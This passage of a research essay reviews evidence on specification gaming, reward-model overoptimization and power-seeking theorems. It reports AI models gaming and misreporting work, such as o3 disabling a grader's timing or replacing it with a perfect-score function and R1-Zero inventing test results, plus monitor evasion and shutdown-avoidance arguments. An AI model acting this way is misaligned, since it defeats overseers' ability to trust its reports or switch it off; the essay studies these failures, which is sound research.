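The policy that training finds is also not necessarily safer than the one it misses. In Mei and Xiao's example with three actions, suppose that the action with reward 1.0 is an honest solution to a hard problem, the one with reward 0.9 is a cheat, and the one with reward 0.1 is a failed attempt. The best policy is completely honest. But if the model starts out cheating 5% of the time and solving the problem honestly 1% of the time, policy gradient first trains it to cheat, then takes thousands of steps to train it to solve the problem honestly.

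## How often does training find loopholes in practice?

Real training runs have produced many cheats like the one in that example. This is called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, counted about 60 known examples, and many more have appeared since.

In each of these cases, a search method that couldn't compare all possible solutions still found one that its designers had missed.

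### Four older cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Nobody showed that this was the best possible way to score, and the agent could easily have reached it in small steps, because even a clumsy loop earned some points and each extra hit earned more.

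In the second case, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. So they added smaller rewards along the way, such as 0.25 for lifting the brick, compared with 1 for stacking it. In one version they measured the lift from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna's group explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which flipping the brick raises.

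The arm learned nothing without the small rewarded steps, but flipping the brick was probably not the highest-scoring behavior. The arm collects reward at every time step, so with the values above, it would earn 25 points for 100 time steps beside a flipped brick and 100 points for the same time beside a finished stack. If the faulty version used similar values, the arm flipped the brick because training didn't reach the optimum. In another failed version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

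Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used evolutionary search to train networks with 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. In each round they made 798 copies of the current network with small random changes, played a game with each copy, and moved the weights toward an average of the 50 best. This method doesn't use gradients, but it is still local search. In Q\*bert, one training run found a bug that nobody had reported. After the player finishes the first level in a certain way, the game doesn't move on to the next level, and the player collects nearly a million points.

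Learning to finish the level earned points at every stage, but triggering the bug seems to have been partly luck. The trained network triggered it in only 8 of 30 test games. The networks from the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 games, which is too low for either to have triggered it even once. The same method missed an obvious improvement in another game, Seaquest, where most runs settled on a poor strategy of sitting at the bottom of the sea and shooting until the oxygen ran out.

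*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case with no visible path of small improvements leading to the loophole. An evolutionary system called GenProg was repairing faulty computer programs, and it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them every candidate got a perfect score. This case is weaker evidence about neural networks than the other three, because a small edit can completely change what a program does, while one step of SGD hardly changes a network.

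### What happens with a bigger network

We can't learn from single cases what makes loopholes more likely, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each one, then measured how the agents did on the "true" reward it stood in for. Depending on the task, the agents' largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

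In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that is merging onto a highway. The true reward increases as journeys get shorter, while the flawed one increases with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Suppose 20 cars all travel at 10 meters per second if the agent's car merges. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 might travel at 12, which raises the average to 11.4 even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

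The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one version of the Atari game, longer training also lowered the true reward after first raising it. Letting the agent control a car's acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward too, while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

None of this required a global search. Pan and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning methods, and a larger network or a longer run was often enough for training to find a loophole. The flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together, so developers might have thought the flawed reward was a good measure. They wouldn't have discovered the problem by testing small networks either.

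The sudden drops are differences between separate networks of different sizes, though, so they don't show that any single training run jumped from good behavior to bad. The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks gave patients safer but more expensive treatment, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was cost. For four of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did no harm.

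### Rates in language models

Researchers have begun to count how often language models cheat, not just collect examples. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. ("Reward hacking" is the more common name for specification gaming, though some people use it more broadly.) Instead, o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the function the software needed to time the program properly.

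How often o3 cheated depended on the tasks. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, or because those tasks are harder.

Later models show how much the rate can change. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the model had deliberately used a trick that affected its grade. These are their results for a set of programming tasks called SWE-Bench Pro:

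| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of these violations were simple. The tasks ask a model to fix a bug in a real project, and the project's stored history sometimes contained the fix its programmers later made, which a model could look up and copy.

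Access to the project history and the internet may have differed between tests, so Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models are more honest. The table also leaves out failed tasks, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, the task disappears from that model's row. This explains only a little of the drop in cheating between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

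### Learned in training or worked out during the task?

METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. These rates therefore don't directly measure how often training finds a loophole. A model might cheat because training reinforced that kind of cheating, or it might work out a new cheat while doing the task. SGD discovers the cheat only in the first case, since the second involves runtime search, which can look for loopholes that never came up in training.

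In some experiments, researchers have observed models learning to exploit loopholes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model graded another's answers during training. With a weak grader, the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward of every answer, which is rarely possible. In every repetition of the experiment, models trained with a flawed checker ended up with less true reward than models trained with the exact one.

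Anthropic's best-known study of the subject, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, used real coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat, so the study provides little evidence of how often training finds cheats unaided. Its main result was that the model that learned to cheat also became more deceptive and sometimes attempted sabotage. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model's bad behavior hardly spread.

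Another approach is to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, and the models exploited them in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model trained further with reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretraining but then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four such pairs in eight settings. In one setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by logging an invalid sale. The models with more reinforcement learning gamed the tasks between 32% and 170% more often.

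The increase was much larger on coding tasks (301% on average) than on other tasks (43%). This fits the idea that the models learned to cheat during training, much of which used coding problems. But part of the increase may come from greater ability, since in one setting the earlier models often couldn't get far enough into the task to cheat.

Evidence also suggests that models work out exploits during a task. In 72% of the runs with an exploit, Thaman found that the model had explicitly justified it in its written reasoning. In one of these runs, R1-Zero had to train and test a small machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its work and noticed that the script never opened the trained model. It then invented plausible test results and submitted an empty file. Training could have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, but it probably hadn't taught it about that script's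 weakness.

Nishimura-Gasparian's group also varied how long six models could reason before acting. All six gamed the tasks more often with more reasoning, although for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models were at least as likely to cheat without reasoning as with it, which looks more like a habit. METR saw something similar in a task where models often tried to read the answers from a file that didn't exist.

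A model can also have the habit even when it can identify the behavior as unwanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intentions, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits reinforced in training and how much from a general style of reasoning. Outsiders would need the developers' training records to find out.

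### Gaming the task and seeking the reward

Alex Turner claims that trained systems do not aim for reward, and he does not think this cheating refutes the claim. He says that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviors. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The other is reward optimization, where a system chooses actions to raise its reward signal as an end in itself. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming.

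*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support, arguing that a system that mainly pursued reward would have taken such an easy opportunity much more often. But the model did sometimes tamper with its reward without any training on that specific act.

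Turner considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unless someone deliberately aims for it. He would count himself wrong if a trained system chose a higher reward over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. He also predicts that even if such a system appeared, its behavior would depend on training text about badly behaved AI and would not come from reinforcement learning alone.

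This test is stricter than Turner's definition, which includes systems that choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering with anything. The contrastive-belief experiments by Højmark and colleagues, where o3 increasingly did what it believed graders rewarded, would therefore not count against the prediction. The two behaviors are also hard to tell apart in practice. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always returned a perfect score. That looks a lot like tampering with a reward, even though the score had no effect on o3's training.

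The motive matters little to whether local search finds loopholes, but it matters more for predicting what a system will do later. A model with a habit of writing test answers into its code may do nothing unusual when there are no tests, while a model that wants reward has a reason to look for new ways to control that reward.

### What the record leaves out

Published lists of examples show that training can find loopholes, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 and published a selection that they call "greatest hits," so the experiments where evolution worked as intended were left out. Krakovna's list has 60 examples, but they could have come from a few hundred projects or from a hundred thousand.

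Counting cheats in a fixed set of runs is better, but the result still depends on how many loopholes the tasks contain. One solution is to plant loopholes, so software can detect automatically when a model exploits one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes 21 text games built this way, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for 89 computing tasks. In the games, some planted bugs were much easier to find than others, and the rate of cheating varied widely even between bugs of the same type, so the known exploits may be mostly the ones that are easy to find.

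An experiment with light-seeking robots, also in Lehman's collection, suggests why. The researchers expected evolution to produce a robot that steered smoothly toward a lamp, but many of the robots spun toward it. A large share of the possible settings make a robot spin, while few provide the delicate balance needed for smooth steering. Spinning wasn't a cheat, and it was more reliable than smooth steering. But the same logic applies to loopholes, since a search is more likely to find a loophole if it can be exploited with many different settings.

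Every count of exploits leaves out the ones nobody noticed. METR tried two ways of catching cheats in the same runs of an older Claude model. Checking unusually high scores found three cases, and asking another model to read the transcripts found four, with only two cases found by both. If the two methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, so both methods would have missed one cheat. The real number could easily be higher, because a subtle cheat is likely to be missed by both.

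Some exploits work only if nobody notices them. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. Ofria found out only because copying rates in the main population kept rising. METR worries about a similar effect in language models, because penalizing the cheats a monitor catches also rewards those it misses.

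These gaps mostly make the rates uncertain, but a few well-documented cases are enough to show that training can find loopholes without reaching a global optimum. The Lego arm probably settled on a cheat that earned much less reward than the intended task would have, and the Q\*bert network found its bug with a search method that got stuck in other games. Premise 4, that bad behavior appears only at or very near the highest-scoring option, is therefore false for ordinary cheating, so a critic who relies on it has to limit it to catastrophic behavior.

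There is much less evidence that training will find the worst loophole available. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when asked to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks, found at least one in 22% of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. Luo's group tested models on a slightly newer version of that benchmark without asking them to cheat, and found violations on between 0% and 13% of the passed tasks they compared. The two studies used different models and methods, but the gap suggests that models leave many loopholes unused. The models may not have looked for them, or may have recognized them and chosen to do the task properly.

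Closing the easy loopholes may leave others open. After Luo and colleagues removed the stored fix from the history of one SWE-Bench Pro project, the old trick stopped working, but one of seven new attempts found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the same system.

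## How much optimization does a flawed objective need before it does harm?

A model that exploits a loophole may still do most of its task well. Whether a flawed objective does harm overall depends partly on how strongly training optimizes for it. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Researchers call the measure a proxy because it stands in for a true value that is harder to observe.

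Local search offers real protection if a proxy does harm only at its exact maximum, but very little if the harm starts halfway there.

### A clinic with 100 hours

Suppose an AI divides a clinic's 100 staff hours a week between appointments and follow-up calls. Both help patients, with diminishing returns, which we can model as a true value of √a + √f, where a is the hours spent on appointments and f is the hours spent on calls. The clinic only counts appointments, so the AI's objective is √a. It starts with 25 hours of appointments and gradually moves hours from calls to appointments.

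| Appointments | Follow-up calls | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The true value rises at first because the clinic had too few appointments. It falls back to its starting level when the proxy reaches 87% of its maximum, and every split with a higher proxy score is worse than the start, whichever search method finds it. Stopping short of the maximum still reduces the harm, because moving the last ten hours lowers the true value by 2.6 points, more than moving the previous 40 combined.

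Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind, which makes Russell's claim about unconstrained variables precise. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better;
- the proxy includes only some of these attributes, rises with each of them, and never changes;
- resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another;
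- going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level one cares to name;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough;
- the AI pushes the proxy all the way toward its highest possible value.

Under these conditions, the true value eventually drops below any chosen level, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. Consider a state with the highest proxy score among those whose true value reaches that level. The AI can still raise the score from there by lowering the omitted attribute slightly to increase a measured one, and every state with a higher score has a true value below the chosen level.

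The last assumption is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Harm begins at a threshold below the maximum, so a local search that passes the threshold also causes harm. But the theorem doesn't show how far below the maximum the threshold is.

### Which policies count?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. Optimizing here means any search, such as SGD, that tends to move toward policies with more proxy reward. They write that it "does not refer to finding a global, or even local, optimum". They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

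One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of any two of the eight possible cleaning plans.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.6. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The first policy now scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

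Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that can choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Random policies can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction, so if the two rewards rank policies differently, some adjustment raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The result still holds when only policies with close to the best proxy reward are considered. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

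Neural networks usually output probabilities, so the negative result is closer to practice. However, it shows only that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one. The definition also ignores how much true reward is lost, and it counts policies that training is very unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for that. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight such cases by how likely training is to encounter them. In reinforcement learning, that likelihood depends heavily on what the agent tries, which in turn depends on its pretraining.

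### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can move a language model before its true score falls. Their proxies were reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a larger reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges. They treated its "gold" score as the true score and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers for the proxies.

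They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite, so the model's weights don't change. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured distance from the starting model by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

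best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting model scores 0. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier fall.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With sample values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a score of 1.25 at d = 2.5. The divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per question. Beyond that point, more optimization lowers the gold score, even though picking the best of 1,400 answers is far from a global search over every possible answer.

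In practice, though, sampling more answers past the peak doesn't lower the score much. At 60,000 answers, the most Gao and colleagues tried, the score in this example would still be 1.16. It would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Under its formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d.

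Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the true score and the error are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has a true score 2 points above average, on average, so the average true score keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

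Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more, since gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. That is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and warn that their formulas may fail for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

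The same pattern has since appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to satisfy checklists for medical answers, with a cheap AI judge deciding which items each answer met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one scored the model on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

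These results count against premise 4 of the critics' charge for ordinary quality, because the true score starts to fall before the proxy reaches its maximum. They are less informative about catastrophe, because all of these scores are averages. An average can stay high despite rare disasters, as with the imitating car, or fall a long way because of nothing worse than padded answers.

### Stopping early

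If the true score rises before it falls, developers could stop optimizing at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied when this works, using small artificial problems such as crossing a grid to reach a goal. The researchers drew true rewards at random and built proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward dropped as they optimized the proxy harder. That share depends on which proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks, but it shows that pushing a flawed proxy to its maximum is often harmless.

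Their explanation is geometric. If each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, in a new direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The true reward can therefore start falling long before training reaches the corner where the proxy is highest.

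This leads to a stopping rule. If developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, they can stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. For an angle of 30°, the threshold is half the steepest rate. The rule prevented every drop in the true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is that large because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall. If developers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

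Developers of language models often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve the score at a given distance from the starting point. They note that the result may depend on their training settings.

How far a model can safely move also depends on how much people have told the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

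√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of human comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further can't increase the achievable gain, and it risks overoptimization. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

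Another option is to make the proxy harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues scored each training step on a random part of the checklist, so that no single trick earned reward every time. With about half the items removed at each step, the drop in score on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. The best score during training rose only slightly.

All these remedies need some information about the true value, and stronger judges are expensive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a warning sign that developers can calculate from the trained model's own probabilities, without a second judge.

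### When is a flawed proxy good enough?

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for proxy failure is both too weak and too strong. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the proxy measures only happiness, and neither can fall below zero. Resources limit the two so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started at (2, 2), so even complete optimization of a flawed proxy can be an improvement. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, but the theorem guarantees harm only if beauty could fall much lower.

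The condition is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a worst possible level. For example, the clinic's value can't go below zero, but full optimization still makes the clinic worse.

Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose that, for at least one omitted feature, every possible world with the minimum amount of it is worse than the present one. Then completely optimizing the proxy must leave us worse off, because it drives all omitted features to their minimum. A university department that maximizes its number of publications might meet this condition if no number of papers could make up for all of them being completely insignificant.

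This argument relies on the optimum, since the omitted features reach their minimum only there. Neth acknowledges that the argument is about the long run and that proxies can do good in the meantime. In a model like this one, where everything changes smoothly, policies close enough to the optimum are also worse than the starting policy. But "close enough" could mean 87% of the maximum, as in the clinic, or 99.99%.

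A recent argument about catastrophe assumes even more. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They point out that a robot with an untrained network just falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximized a random reward might rearrange the whole world. They prove that, to avoid catastrophe, a proxy must contain at least a certain amount of information about what people want:

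bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. D grows as the results of maximizing a random reward get worse relative to the safety threshold.

This bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, maximizing a random reward typically yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, which is only about 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme cases in mind, where describing a single outcome takes terabytes and a safe proxy has to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing about those outside its own group. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so I think the theorem shows how a catastrophe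 could happen better than it shows how likely one is.

The same paper also proves a result in favor of partial optimization, called Goldilocks' Law. Even when a proxy can carry only a little information, some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, will do better than the starting point, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly show that small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment and the AI doesn't waste resources. In the clinic's first week, an extra hour of appointments adds about 0.10 to the true value, while the lost follow-up calls subtract only 0.06. People can then change the proxy as the balance shifts.

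Neth recommends the less demanding approach of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. For this to work with an AI system, the system must let people switch it off, and people must notice the decline in time. Patients who miss their follow-up calls might get worse only months later, after the AI has moved all 100 hours to appointments.

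## Do the power-seeking theorems depend on optimal policies?

Neth's approach works only if an AI system lets people switch it off. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent that, and several researchers have since tried to prove this formally. The best-known theorem is about agents that act optimally, so critics can object that training never produces such agents. Later versions avoid this objection by dropping optimality, and they keep most of the conclusion. But they also keep an assumption about which goals an agent might have, which is much harder to defend.

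### Power as what an agent could achieve on average

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor, γ, can make later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

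The power of a state is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from this state − reward of the state itself)

The subtraction leaves out what the agent gets just for being there already, and the fraction turns a total into an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state the agent can only stay where it is, so the power is 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With ten states to choose from, the power is 10/11.

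These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them rewarded only the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and his coauthors therefore start from any reward function and compare it with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states.

### Three fruits and two paths

Suppose a robot comes to a fork, with a cherry on the left path and an apple and a banana on the right. It can take only one fruit. Its scores for the three are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows what three kinds of robot do with each of the six possible orders. The satisficer picks at random among the fruits that score at least 3.

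| Scores for cherry, apple, banana | Maximizer takes | Minimizer takes | Satisficer's chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | cherry | banana | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | cherry | apple | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | apple | banana | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | banana | apple | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | apple | cherry | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | banana | cherry | 100% |

The maximizer goes right in four cases out of six. Whenever the cherry has the top score, swapping its score with either the apple's or the banana's sends the robot right. So for any three scores, going right is optimal for at least two thirds of their permutations.

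Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. If one path offers a copy of everything another offers, but with different states, it is optimal for at least as many permutations. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, the optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for at least half of the permutations, ignoring ties. In the game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost ends up at one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

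The paper acknowledges that its setting is far from practice. Its results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and it notes that designers don't choose reward functions at random, since they "usually try to specify a good reward function."

### Satisficers go right too

In the table, the minimizer also goes right in four of the six cases. The satisficer goes right two thirds of the time on average, as would a robot that ignored the scores and rolled a die. These rates match because a robot that looks only at the scores, and not at which fruit has them, must take each fruit equally often over the six orders. Two of the three fruits are on the right, so it goes right two thirds of the time, however well or badly it optimizes.

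Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, built a theory on this observation. They call a procedure retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever its settings lead it to A, swapping some of the rewards leads it to B. Suppose that n different swaps do this, and that no two of them ever produce the same settings. Then each choice of settings that leads to A has n others that lead to B, so at least n times as many permutations of the rewards lead to B as to A. In the fruit example, n is 2. If staying alive leaves 500 times as many outcomes available as dying, n is 500.

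"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" shows that retargetable decision-makers include maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that pick the best of a few randomly drawn options, and agents that choose higher-scoring options more often but not always. A procedure that does the same thing whatever the rewards are is not retargetable.

Some fairly reasonable procedures aren't retargetable either. For example, a satisficer might consider the cherry first, because it is the most familiar fruit, and stop at the first fruit that scores at least 3. It would take the cherry in four cases out of six. It resembles the agent that stops at four buckets of water because it tries simple plans first. A maximizer can't have such a bias unless the options are tied. Dropping optimality therefore makes the theorem more general, but it also allows biases that could make an agent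 more or less likely to seek power. The theorem applies only if those biases are weak enough for a change of reward to overcome them.

The die-rolling robot also needs enough skill to reach whichever fruit it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who pressed buttons at random would soon die.

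### When can training change where an agent goes?

Training can be retargetable in the same way. Developers choose a reward function, training produces a policy, and the policy leads to some outcome. Suppose that for every reward function that trains the agent to end up in A, a swap of rewards would train it to end up in B. Then at least as many permutations of the reward function lead to B as to A, even if the trained policy isn't optimal.

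Turner and Tadepalli apply this criterion to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room. An agent that maximized a reward based on the screen after 1,000 steps would nearly always leave, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside. But finding the best screen by brute force would mean comparing about 10^699 sequences of moves, since the agent has five choices at each step.

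The next case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of the game for each item it is holding. DQN, a well-known method from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. Rewards for items in other rooms never affect its training, so changing those rewards can't make it leave. DQN is therefore not retargetable here, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

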